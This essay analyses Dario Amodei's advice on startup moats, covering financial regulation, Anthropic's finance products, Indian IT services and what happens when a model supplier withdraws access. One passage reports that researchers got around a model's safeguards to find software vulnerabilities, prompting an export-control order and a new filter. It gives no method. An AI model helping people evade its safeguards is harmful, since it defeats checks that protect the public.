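Financial regulation seems to be a stronger barrier than a shortage of biologists, because a company that hires bankers still needs a licence to run a bank. Amodei relied on this barrier when he told Kamath that it made no sense for Anthropic to do the work of "dealing with the financial services industry", according to The Singju Post's transcript. But Anthropic had already been selling Claude for Financial Services for seven months, and Amodei had mentioned the product earlier in the interview.

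The two statements can be reconciled if "dealing with" the industry means running a bank rather than selling software to one. But the phrase describes a supplier at least as well as a bank, and Kamath had asked about someone building an application, which is also software. The narrow reading therefore leaves out most of the founders Amodei was reassuring.

### What the rules require

Suppose a startup in Bengaluru wants to charge savers for advice on which shares to buy, using Claude for most of the analysis. It must first register with the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator, under the Investment Advisers Regulations of 2013. Its advisers must hold particular qualifications and pass an exam. The firm must set aside a deposit, which reaches 1 million rupees once it has more than 1,000 clients. It must also keep a record of its advice and the reasoning behind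 it for at least five years, and have an outside professional audit its compliance every year.

Since December 2024 the regulations have also covered AI. An adviser that uses an AI tool must tell clients the extent of that use, and is solely responsible for advice based on the tool's output. If Claude misreads a company's debts and a client loses money, the startup can't shift responsibility to Anthropic.

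The United States has similar rules under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. A firm that gives paid advice on securities generally registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or with a state if it manages less than about $100 million. It owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must put their interests ahead of its own. SEC-registered firms must appoint a chief compliance officer, review their procedures every year and keep most records for five years. Under the SEC's Marketing Rule, they also need a reasonable basis to believe they can prove the important factual claims in their advertisements.

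These duties make an audit trail necessary. If a client complains that a fund was too risky for her, the firm has to show what it knew about her, what it recommended and why. When an AI model helped, the firm will also want to know which documents the model used and who approved its suggestion. If an employee uses a chatbot through a personal account, the firm may have none of these records.

Regulators also expect banks to validate the models they use for decisions such as lending. People who did not build the model test it on past cases, check whether it treats any group of borrowers wrongly, and repeat the tests when it changes. Anthropic releases a new Claude model every two or three months, so a bank that adopted each one for lending would be testing almost continuously.

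Regulation therefore protects a licensed firm partly by making rivals spend money before they can earn any. Much of the cost is also fixed, which helps large firms most. If compliance staff, audits and record-keeping cost $200,000 a year, that is $2,000 per client for a firm with 100 clients and $20 for a firm with 10,000. A newly licensed startup has some protection from startups that don't yet have a licence, but it is at a disadvantage against established advisers.

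### Selling to the firm that holds the licence

None of these rules prevents Anthropic from selling Claude to a licensed adviser. The adviser registers, keeps the records and answers to the client, and Anthropic doesn't need an adviser's licence to supply the tool. SEBI's rule on AI explicitly places the whole responsibility on the adviser.

A startup that sells research software to the same adviser doesn't need a licence either, so the licensing rules don't keep its competitors out. Kamath's own company, Zerodha, is a licensed stockbroker and has the protection Amodei described, but a founder in JP Nagar who sells Zerodha a tool for summarising company accounts doesn't have that protection.

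Anthropic also needs less knowledge of regulation than Amodei suggested, because its partners and customers can supply it. Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2025) lists consulting firms as partners from the start. One of them, PwC, offered a tool that breaks regulations into separate obligations and checks for gaps in a client's compliance. Customers also know their own rules and can adapt Anthropic's tools to their risk policies and approval procedures.

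Regulation still affects suppliers indirectly. A bank is responsible for what its suppliers do with its data, so it examines them before signing a contract and may be reluctant to repeat the process with a replacement. Sacra counts banking compliance among the reasons why Rogo, a startup that sells AI software to investment banks, is hard to replace once a bank has adopted it. But this protects whichever supplier a bank adopts first, which in many banks was or will be Anthropic.

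### What Anthropic has sold to finance

Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services on 15 July 2025. It connected Claude to market data from companies such as FactSet and to customers' own databases, and linked each figure to its source. The hedge fund Bridgewater had been building on Claude since 2023. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Financial Services to Power Data-Driven Decisions* reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund was also a customer and that new customers get six weeks of training. According to Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*, the company added a version that works inside Excel in October 2025, along with ready-made instructions for jobs such as valuing a company from its expected cash flows.

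It expanded four more times in 2026.

| Date | Product | Customers and partners named |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude for Financial Services | Bridgewater, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, AIG, Norway's sovereign wealth fund |
| February 2026 | plug-ins for investment banking and wealth management | FactSet, LPL, Orion |
| May 2026 | ten agents for banks, insurers and asset managers | FIS, Carlyle, Walleye Capital |
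| September 2026 | Claude for Financial Advisors | Charles Schwab, Dynasty Financial |
| October 2026 | more connections for advisers | Invesco, CAIS, 55ip |

Anthropic developed one of the February plug-ins with FactSet, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026). LPL and Orion agreed to use the wealth management tools, as InvestmentNews' *LPL, Orion add Anthropic's new AI for advisors* (2026) reports.

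The ten agents, released on 5 May, took on more of the work that regulation creates. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes a "KYC screener" for the know-your-customer checks that banks must make on new clients. It collects a company's documents, reviews them and prepares doubtful cases for the compliance department. Other agents reconcile accounts, review financial statements and draft pitchbooks, the presentations that bankers use to win business. When an agent runs on Anthropic's own platform, a log records its decisions and every use of a tool, so compliance staff can inspect them. FIS, which supplies technology to thousands of financial institutions, said it was building an agent with Anthropic that would cut money-laundering investigations from days to minutes.

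Anthropic leaves the final decision to the customer, whose staff review and approve the work before anyone files it or acts on it. That keeps responsibility with the licensed firm. In May, Anthropic said its best model for finance led a test of financial research tasks with a score of 64.37 per cent, which means it failed more than a third of them. The score had been 55.3 per cent the previous October. Research by DeepVest, which InvestmentNews cited in February, found errors in mainstream models' answers to 85 per cent of investment management prompts. The two tests used different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly, but both found too many errors for an adviser to send out answers unchecked.

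On the day of the launch, Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026) called Anthropic the dominant AI provider on Wall Street, though OpenAI had released financial tools of its own. Anthropic had also just announced a $1.5 billion joint venture with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and other investors, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents* (2026). FactSet supplies Claude with data and had helped to build the February plug-in, but its shares still fell by as much as 8.1 per cent after the agents came out, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026).

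Claude for Financial Advisors followed on 14 September. In *Anthropic’s 'big deal' Claude for Financial Advisors feels the love* (Rogers, 2026), Shirl Penney of Dynasty Financial Partners said the day was as big a moment as any in his career. An adviser types a short command before a client meeting, and Claude fetches the investment results, the financial plan and the notes of the last meeting from three separate programs, then writes the agenda. The first version had eight such workflows and connections to 11 outside products. Anthropic was now selling a workflow that checks an adviser's marketing against the SEC's Marketing Rule, though seven months earlier Amodei had given the difficulty of knowing the rules as a reason to stay out of finance.

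InvestmentNews' *Anthropic debuts Claude For Advisors to augment, not supplant, existing advisor tech* (2026) concludes that Anthropic does not seem to be trying to replace advisers' existing software, at least for now. This is a reasonable reading for companies that hold the client's portfolio or financial plan, because Claude needs their data. It is less reassuring for the AI startups Hazel, Slant and Jump. According to the same analysis, their products add an adviser-friendly layer to models from OpenAI or Anthropic, with stored prompts, connections to data and calculators for arithmetic that models can't do reliably. Claude for Financial Advisors supplies much of that layer directly. Jump has responded by building on it, and in October it announced new Claude skills that turn an adviser's conversations with clients into lists of next steps (Rogers, 2026, *Anthropic extends reach into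 advisory industry with slew of new partners*).

These startups may still have an advantage on price. Anthropic recommends its enterprise plan to advisers for its security controls, and the plan costs $20 per user per month, plus usage, with a minimum of 20 users. A firm with five advisers would have to pay for 20 seats, which comes to $80 a month per adviser before usage charges. Estimates of total cost range from about $70 to $120 a month for a typical adviser, and some pay more than $300. The startups mostly charge a flat fee, which a small firm can budget for. But the startups pay the labs by usage, so they face the same risk Cursor did if their customers start giving long tasks to agents.

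### Rogo and Charles Schwab

Rogo's software finds financial data, updates a bank's Excel models and drafts documents for clients. *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points out that Rogo owns none of the main components. The models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the data from companies such as PitchBook, and the spreadsheet software from Microsoft.

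Rogo has still grown quickly. In February 2026 it had more than 25,000 users at 150 institutions, and by August it had more than 40,000 at over 300. The average number of users per institution fell from about 167 to 133, so the newer customers were probably smaller or had only begun to use the software. Sacra puts the price at about $3,300 per user per year. If all 40,000 paid that, Rogo would take in $132 million a year, before discounts and extra charges for data. The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* reports that revenue has also risen at Hebbia, a rival with similar software, while both companies face doubts about whether the labs will put them out of business.

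Rogo raised $160 million in April at a $2 billion valuation. Bloomberg's *Sequoia Invests in AI Tool That Could Replace Junior Bankers* (2025) had reported a $750 million valuation for the previous round in October, so the valuation more than doubled in about six months. The Chinese article says three months because it counts from January, when the previous round closed. Rogo (2026) announced the new round on 29 April, six days before Anthropic released its pitchbook agent, so the customers Rogo has added since the release are better evidence than the valuation that it can compete with Anthropic.

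In a podcast interview translated in 华尔街见闻's *华尔街最火的“金融AI”创始人*, Rogo's co-founder and chief executive, Gabe Stengel, argues that finance consists of many small markets, each with its own data and rules. He says specialising in them could bring Rogo $5 billion in revenue, which would be too little to be worth Anthropic's effort. For example, he says the labs won't handle confidential information that could move a share price, where a bank must be able to reconstruct every step for a regulator, or run the data rooms where merging companies exchange documents.

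The second example is already weaker. Anthropic hasn't built a data room, but in May it connected Claude to those of Intralinks, an established provider, so a banker can search one without Rogo. Stengel's argument about confidential information is stronger. Before it began selling widely, Rogo spent about two years separating clients' data, controlling access and obtaining security certificates. Anthropic's logs and permissions cover part of this, but a bank would still have to work out which of its own teams may see which deal. Rogo sends former bankers and engineers to customers to do that kind of work. Hanson (2026), in *Rogo*, counted 193 employees at the company in July, and a frontier lab could hire that many without much difficulty if it decided the business was worth pursuing after all.

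Banks seem unwilling to choose between Claude and Rogo. Citi uses Claude in its platform for software developers and joined Barclays, BNP Paribas and other banks in a recent investment of about $30 million in Rogo. JPMorgan also backed Rogo through its investment arm, and its subsidiary 55ip offers a tax tool through Claude for Financial Advisors. These investments help Rogo because a bank that owns part of a supplier has a reason to keep using it, but the banks can still move work to Claude whenever they like.

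Charles Schwab is in a much stronger position. It is a licensed broker and custodian, which means it holds the shares and cash that independent advisers manage for their clients. Nearly 17,000 advisory firms use it, about 11,000 of them with less than $100 million under management, according to Cohen (2026), in *Schwab offers $4,800 credit to cover Claude enterprise seat cost for RIAs*. When Schwab agreed to connect its data to Claude, it set the terms. Claude can read account information but can't place a trade or move money. Schwab hides account numbers, withholds social security numbers, and doesn't let Anthropic keep the data to train models. It also gives new subscribers a $4,800 credit, which covers 20 seats for a year.

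Schwab can do this because an adviser's AI has limited use without access to the accounts. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, says the company is also blocking unauthorised logins by consumer agents, including OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. A licence alone would not give a company this power. A new broker with no customers has to follow the same rules as Schwab, but Anthropic would have little reason to accept the new broker's conditions.

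A company that bears financial risk is protected in a different way, because rivals need capital to take on the same risk. The insurer AIG told Anthropic that, in early use, Claude had helped it review new business more than five times as fast and had raised the accuracy of its data from 75 per cent to over 90 per cent. AIG keeps the profit if this helps it price policies better, and it pays the claims if Claude overlooks a flood risk. Neither Anthropic nor a startup selling underwriting software could take over the insurance revenue without holding capital against those claims.

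Rogo may eventually move into regulated business. Stengel would like to charge for each good investment idea instead of for each user, and to let buyers' and sellers' AI agents negotiate deals through Rogo. In the United States, selling investment ideas tailored to a client can make a company an investment adviser, and taking a fee that depends on a sale of securities is one of the usual signs of a broker. Rogo might then have to register and take on compliance costs and liabilities that its customers bear today. Registration would also create a barrier that Anthropic could not overcome by releasing another plug-in.

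## Indian IT services: relationships and knowledge of institutions as protection

India's IT services companies earn much of their money from programmers' work, which AI is making cheap. Amodei told Kamath that the companies' relationships and knowledge of how institutions work would become more valuable as a result. By late 2026 the largest companies were still growing slowly and still hiring, but their clients were getting much of the savings from AI through lower prices.

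### What the companies sell

Companies such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro write, maintain and run software for other businesses, many of them in the United States and Europe. They also take over office work such as accounting and payroll. The industry has revenue of about $315 billion a year, according to *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Tuoi Tre News.

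Kashish, who writes for a newsletter from Kamath's company, Zerodha, says Indian IT companies grew by taking work that cost $150 an hour in New York, giving it to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that, and keeping the difference. To take on more work, they hired more engineers. According to HFS Research, which studies the industry, most long-term contracts for looking after software and computer systems still set the price by effort, headcount or the number of tickets (requests to fix something).

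Suppose a British insurer's claims system needs 1,000 hours of maintenance a month. If its own staff cost $150 an hour and an Indian supplier charges $30, outsourcing saves the insurer $120,000 a month. If AI then cuts the work to 200 hours, the supplier's monthly revenue falls from $30,000 to $6,000. The insurer's saving also falls, to $24,000, so it may prefer to do the work itself and avoid the trouble of managing a supplier. Industry executives told Reuters that they are losing some work in this way.

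### Amodei's case

Amodei said he had met all the major Indian IT companies in October 2025 and that Anthropic was beginning to work with most or all of them. He therefore had a commercial reason to be encouraging, but he still expected some of their moats to disappear. He expected others to matter more, such as work in the physical world, relationships with people, and knowledge of how institutions work.

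The insurer shows what he meant by the last of these. If it replaces its claims system, AI can write much of the new one. But someone still has to find out why the old system treats certain flood claims differently, persuade the finance department to accept the new reports, and choose a weekend for the changeover. A supplier that has maintained the system for 15 years probably knows whom to ask and which manager can block the project.

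Amodei expected such knowledge to gain value because of Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967, about the limits of using many processors to speed up a program. The law gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the improved part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

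A 100-day software project might have 60 days of coding and 40 days of meetings, approvals, testing and training. If coding becomes ten times faster (p = 0.6, s = 10), it takes 6 days and the whole project takes 46, a speedup of 2.17. The other work still takes 40 days, but its share of the time rises from 40 per cent to 87 per cent.

Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so faster coding could save at most 6 more. A supplier that halved the other work would save 20 days. Amodei drew the same conclusion when he said companies would come to depend on advantages "that we never really thought of as advantages".

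### Why a bottleneck may not be profitable

Amdahl's law covers time but not prices. If the supplier charges $1,000 a day, its revenue from the project falls from $100,000 to $46,000. To make up the difference, it must charge about $2,170 a day or win more than twice as many projects. It can charge the higher rate only if the client can't get the remaining 40 days of work from someone else for less. Guiding an insurer through a change of software now makes up most of the project, but people who can do it are no scarcer than before. TCS, Infosys, Accenture and many smaller companies employ such people and bid against each other.

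Knowledge of one particular client is scarcer. The supplier that already understands the insurer's old system can charge extra for that knowledge, up to what the insurer would spend on having a rival learn the system. But AI reduces that cost as well, because an agent can read old code and explain what it does. When Anthropic announced a collaboration with Infosys in February 2026, it said the two companies would make it faster and easier to move off ageing systems. Infosys can use this to win clients from suppliers that relied on being the only ones who understood the software, and its rivals can win clients from Infosys in the same way.

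Physical work is harder for a model to take over, but it has been a small part of what these companies sell. TCS is trying to change that by building data centres with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. All of India had about 1.4 gigawatts in early 2026. A competitor would need land, electricity and a lot of money to match it. Kashish expects that customers who rent the machines will also buy other services from TCS, but those customers could just as easily hire Infosys to run the software on the machines.

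### The claim about 5 per cent of a task

Later in the interview, while giving career advice, Amodei said that a person who does 5 per cent of a task while AI does the other 95 per cent becomes 20 times more productive. Amdahl's law gives the same figure when p is 0.95 and the AI's part takes no time, since 1 divided by 0.05 is 20.

A twentyfold gain is therefore the most she could achieve. If the AI does its part ten times as fast as she did and she waits for it, she finishes the task 6.9 times as fast as before. If she does other work while it runs, but spends another 5 per cent of the original time checking its output, she is 10 times as productive. If checking takes 15 per cent, she is 5 times as productive.

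Her employer would also need 20 times as much work for her to do, or one person could replace 20. Amodei acknowledged that things get harder once AI does 99 per cent of a task. The formula gives 100 times at that point, so he was presumably thinking of what happens to demand, or of the last 1 per cent disappearing too.

He called the effect "comparative advantage", but economists use that term differently. To them, a person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less to do it than others would, even if they are better at it. For example, an AI system might be able to write 100 reports or hold 10 client meetings in an hour, while a consultant can write one report or hold one meeting. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each meeting it holds, while she gives up only one. They therefore produce the most together if she holds the meetings.

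In Amodei's example, the worker does the last 5 per cent because AI can't yet do it well. This is better called complementarity, because each hour of her work produces more when AI does the rest.

The difference affects her pay. If AI surpassed her at everything, comparative advantage would still give her something useful to do as long as AI capacity was scarce. But if her employer could run another copy of the system for a dollar an hour, and each copy handled 10 meetings an hour, a meeting would cost 10 cents. A client who didn't care whether he met a person or an AI would pay her no more than that.

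### Whether agents could manage the relationships

Kamath doubted that clients would keep caring about human relationships. He said that if he used AI to handle some of his own relationships and conversations, it wasn't far-fetched to assume that agents would maintain most relationships in future. Amodei replied that every chain of companies ends with consumers, who are people. He gave the example of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that AI would replace them. According to Amodei, AI became better at reading scans, but there aren't fewer radiologists, because they now walk patients through the results.

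Amodei gave no employment figures, but he was right that radiology jobs had not vanished, at least up to 2025, when American hospitals were still struggling to fill posts nine years after Hinton's prediction. His explanation, that patients want conversation, is less convincing, because many radiologists rarely speak to patients and spend much of their day reading scans and reporting to the doctors who ordered them. Better explanations are that demand for scans has grown, many AI tools look for only a few conditions, and a doctor usually has to take responsibility for the report.

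IT companies could also benefit, because clients may order more software as it becomes cheaper, and they need someone to answer for it when it fails. An agent can write the monthly progress report and reply to routine questions. But if a payroll system breaks and 20,000 people aren't paid, the client wants to reach a person who can move engineers off another job and agree to compensation. Kamath is probably right about most conversations between a supplier and its client, but Amodei is probably right about the few that decide whether the client stays.

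Amodei then conceded much of Kamath's point. He said it was possible, "maybe even likely", that AI would in the long run be better than most people at basically everything, including physical work and the human touch. He gave no date and recommended adapting step by step. On this view, relationships and physical work only delay competition from AI. The delay may be long enough for a founder who hopes to sell a company within ten years, but not for the 25-year-old choosing a career whom Kamath had also asked about.

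### The companies in 2026

Anthropic's agreements with Indian IT companies fit Amodei's account of what those companies are good at. In the Infosys announcement, he said there was a big gap between a model that works in a demo and one that works in a regulated industry, and that closing it required domain expertise. In June, TCS said it would give Claude to 50,000 employees, about 8 per cent of its workforce, and set up a business unit devoted to it. TCS and Anthropic also agreed to sell jointly to industries such as banking and healthcare. The chairman of TCS's parent company listed "trusted relationships" among what TCS's side would contribute.

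These agreements help Anthropic reach large companies that might struggle to adopt Claude by themselves. They do less to protect TCS or Infosys from each other, since both can offer Claude to the same bank.

Investors were pessimistic for most of the year, even after the February sell-off in software and data companies had passed. Business Today's *TCS, HCL Tech, Infosys, Wipro among top IT losers* (2026) reported on 8 June that the Nifty IT index, which tracks ten Indian IT companies, had fallen 24 per cent since January. In August the index was down by a fifth, a loss of $73 billion in market value.

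The shares recovered somewhat in late November. On 4 December HCLTech rose nearly 4 per cent while American technology futures fell sharply, according to Business Today's *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?* (2026). Some commentators call this a "reverse-AI trade", in which investors who lose faith in AI shares buy the companies they had expected AI to hurt. EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026) notes that a comparison making this argument included no data on where the money was going. If the explanation is right, the gains reflect doubts about AI companies more than confidence in Indian ones.

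The five largest Indian IT companies added 16,055 employees between April and September, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). That increase of roughly 1 per cent was uneven. HCLTech's workforce shrank by 3,292 in the first three months, then grew by 6,450 in the next three, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter* (2026). Infosys added 4,480 people from July to September but had only 551 more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

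Other data, from the staffing company Xpheno, suggest that headcount at major Indian IT companies fell 3 per cent during 2026 (Mathrubhumi, *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026*, 2026). The two counts probably cover different employers or periods.

These companies have traditionally hired large numbers of graduates for basic coding, with fewer experienced engineers above them. V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, told Reuters that this "pyramid model is gone". That seems premature, since HCLTech hired 6,136 graduates in the September quarter. But its chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, had already told investors that some employees whose work AI had taken over were hard to redeploy because automation was also doing the entry-level work they might have moved to.

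The evidence on prices is worse for the companies. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized company Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work for 25 to 30 per cent less. Vijayakumar estimated that a contract once worth $100 million would now bring in about $80 million. At that rate, a company would have to sell 25 per cent more work to maintain its revenue.

On an earnings call, Infosys's chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, said that new AI work was earning better prices and that savings on existing work would largely go back to clients. This is what one would expect if profit depends on scarcity, because few suppliers can yet prove they are good at the new work, while many can maintain an old system and so have to compete on price.

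The brokerage Nomura expects falling prices to take 3 to 4 per cent off the industry's revenue in the year to March 2027, with some relief in the next two or three quarters, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Another brokerage, Systematix, is more pessimistic about the near to medium term and thinks pressure on traditional services could increase even as demand for AI projects grows, webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026) reports.

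Suppliers are charging for results instead of hours to keep more of the savings. TCS says about 80 per cent of its contracts in finance, human resources and similar services now work this way. If the fee stays the same, TCS gains whenever AI lets it finish with fewer people. Some deals also put the supplier at risk. People familiar with HCLTech's contract with the German utility E.ON told Reuters that HCLTech receives nothing in the first year, and that later payments depend partly on efficiency gains.

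Clients can limit how much of the savings from AI a supplier keeps by signing shorter contracts or reopening existing ones. HFS Research explains that AI produces savings within a few quarters, whereas earlier automation took years. As a result, it says, clients no longer wait for a renewal to ask for a lower price. The largest companies have protected their profits so far. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, reports operating margins of 24 per cent at TCS and 21 per cent at Infosys for the September quarter.

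TCS's revenue for that quarter rose 2.4 per cent from a year earlier in dollars, and Infosys's rose 1.3 per cent. Each said that AI accounted for slightly more than 10 per cent of sales, though they measure it differently. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that Infosys's AI revenue grew by 29 per cent in three months and that its share of sales rose from 8.2 to 10.5 per cent. These figures imply that Infosys's other revenue fell by about 2 per cent that quarter, though the true fall could be smaller if the company now counts some older work as AI.

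Infosys also lowered its growth forecast for the year to between 1 and 2 per cent. AI was only part of the reason, since EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Growth Outlook as Retail and Tech Sales Weaken* (2026) also cites weak sales to retailers and technology companies. HCLTech raised its forecast the same month.

Smaller competitors grew much faster. In the June quarter, revenue rose by 16 per cent at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, compared with 1 to 3 per cent at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Smaller companies find it easier to grow quickly, and Coforge has also bought other businesses. But Phil Fersht, who runs HFS Research, told Reuters that smaller suppliers were winning work by sending senior people to clients quickly and being flexible on price.

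Clients do seem to value experienced people who understand their business, as Amodei predicted. But they are also willing to get such people from a new supplier, so the decades-long client relationships of TCS or Infosys protect them less than he suggested. This helps a founder in Bengaluru who can hire a few experienced people more than it helps the companies he was trying to reassure.

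## When a model supplier withdraws access

Amodei's advice to Kamath was about rivals, but a company with a moat against them can still lose its model supplier. Eight months before the interview, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude access it sold to Windsurf, a coding startup. Less than four months after the interview, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from every customer.

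### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf made a code editor, similar to Cursor, that let users choose among several labs' models. In early June 2025, soon after the news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had less than a week to prepare, according to its notice to users, now online as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

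Other companies that run Claude could supply some of the missing capacity, but not enough. People on free plans and trials lost direct access to the two models, though they could still use them by opening an Anthropic account and giving Windsurf the key. This was also the only way to use the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Paying subscribers kept the older models, with a warning about possible shortages, and Windsurf offered a 25% discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute. Users with their own keys pay Anthropic for every request, so Windsurf was sending some of its users to Anthropic a few weeks after Claude Code became generally available.

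The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports two reasons from Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, and he added that Anthropic was short of computing power. Both may be true, since Anthropic could have cut a customer's supply because of the shortage and chosen Windsurf, which said it had always been willing to pay, because of the expected sale. But when Windsurf lost its supply, OpenAI did not yet own the company and the deal could still have fallen through.

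OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. By 16 July, about six weeks after Anthropic cut Windsurf's access, all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests that OpenAI's involvement had mattered more to Anthropic than the shortage. So much else happened to Windsurf that summer that nobody can say how many customers it lost because of Anthropic. Vibe Coding Weekly reports that Cognition retired the Windsurf name in June 2026 and turned the editor into Devin Desktop.

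Windsurf had already done roughly what Amodei later recommended. It said in its notice that a model wrapper is not hard to build, and that its own value came from how well it understood a customer's existing code, its design, and its security for large companies. These strengths gave customers reasons to stay, but they gave Windsurf no leverage over Anthropic.

### The export-control order of June 2026

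Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received a US government order barring foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

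The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department, which enforces American export controls, lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable would return the next day. Customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

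The order targeted people like Kamath's listeners. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, a startup in JP Nagar would have lost Fable while its American competitors kept it. Orosz (2026) suggested in *The Pulse*, his newsletter for software engineers, that the ban could push companies outside the United States towards capable open-weight models.

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot suspended Fable on 12 June but kept its other Claude models. The suspension caused fairly little disruption because Fable had been on sale for only three days. GitHub had also left it off for business customers until an administrator enabled it, partly because Anthropic required everything users sent and received to be stored for 30 days (GitHub, 2026). Most companies could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. If the government had ordered Opus withdrawn instead, thousands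 of finished products might have stopped working that evening.

Companies looked harder at alternatives during the suspension. The AI Daily Brief's *The Big Ways AI Just Changed* (2026) describes a lot of experimenting with open-weight models and with software that splits work between suppliers, but says it would be "wildly overstating it" to claim that everyone switched.

Fable also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it admitted that the filter also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Those requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. A startup that had tested its product on Fable in June therefore had to test it again in July.

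### What the defences cost

A contract can guarantee a notice period. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 to stop supplying Cursor, it gave the maximum notice in their contract, 76 days, which left the two companies time to negotiate. But the same contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. A founder who hopes to sell a company should check for such a clause, because a buyer will pay less for a product that may lose its model after the sale.

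A startup can also pay to reserve capacity in its contract. Suppose it needs 100 units of computing in its busiest hour and 40 in an average one. If it reserves 100 units at the normal rate, it pays two and a half times that rate for each unit it uses. But a reservation would not have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the order regardless of its contracts.

Using several suppliers protects against more kinds of trouble. The startup puts software called a router between its product and the labs. The router converts each request into the format a lab requires, monitors for errors and slow replies, and switches to another model when one fails. Copilot has an automatic setting of this kind. On 16 July, a fault at a supplier caused up to 31 per cent of Copilot's Fable requests to fail, and users could avoid the problem by choosing the automatic setting or another model (GitHub's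 *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026)).

A supplier that is unavailable 1 per cent of the time is down for more than three and a half days a year. With two such suppliers, both would be down at once for less than an hour a year if their failures were unrelated, but the failures may well be related. While Fable was off, OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 only in government-approved waves, so a startup with accounts at both labs might have been unable to get either lab's newest model.

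The main drawback of routing is the extra testing. Instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with Gemini, so the startup has to check every important task on each model and repeat the checks when a lab releases a new one. The startup also can't rely on anything that only one model can do. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends keeping tests, instructions and project rules in ordinary files, which are much easier to move than a memory stored in one supplier's account.

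Letting customers use their own API key, as Windsurf did, is a cheaper but incomplete solution. Cursor's users could have kept using OpenAI's models that way, but not for Cursor's automatic code completion or for agents running on its servers. Cursor was in little danger anyway, because OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, according to its co-founder Michael Truell.

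A company can also train its own model, as Cursor and Harvey have done. This costs far more than routing, because it takes researchers, computing power and thousands of realistic exercises. It also leaves the company partly dependent on other labs. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi, an open-weight model from China, and Harvey's Tenet has a similar origin. Nobody can withdraw those models, but both companies depend on a Chinese lab for a better starting model next year.

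### Whether to choose open-weight models every time

When Kamath asked whether founders should pick open source every time, Amodei replied that Chinese models in particular did worse in real use than on public tests, and that buyers wanted the best model and cared little about price within a range. He also said that the makers of the Chinese models had trained them on the output of the big American labs' models, a practice called distillation. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that the only thing that matters in the long term is having the smartest model for the task.

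Anthropic sells some of the most expensive models on the market, so it gains if founders believe this. Amodei's evidence was also one-sided, because he was describing what Anthropic sees among its own customers, who had already decided to pay for Claude.

An open-weight model solves Windsurf's problem, because its maker can't switch it off once a startup has downloaded it. But the startup still has to run it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released within days of Fable's withdrawal, has 744 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would need ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, ten cost about $21,600 a month, even when nobody is using the product.

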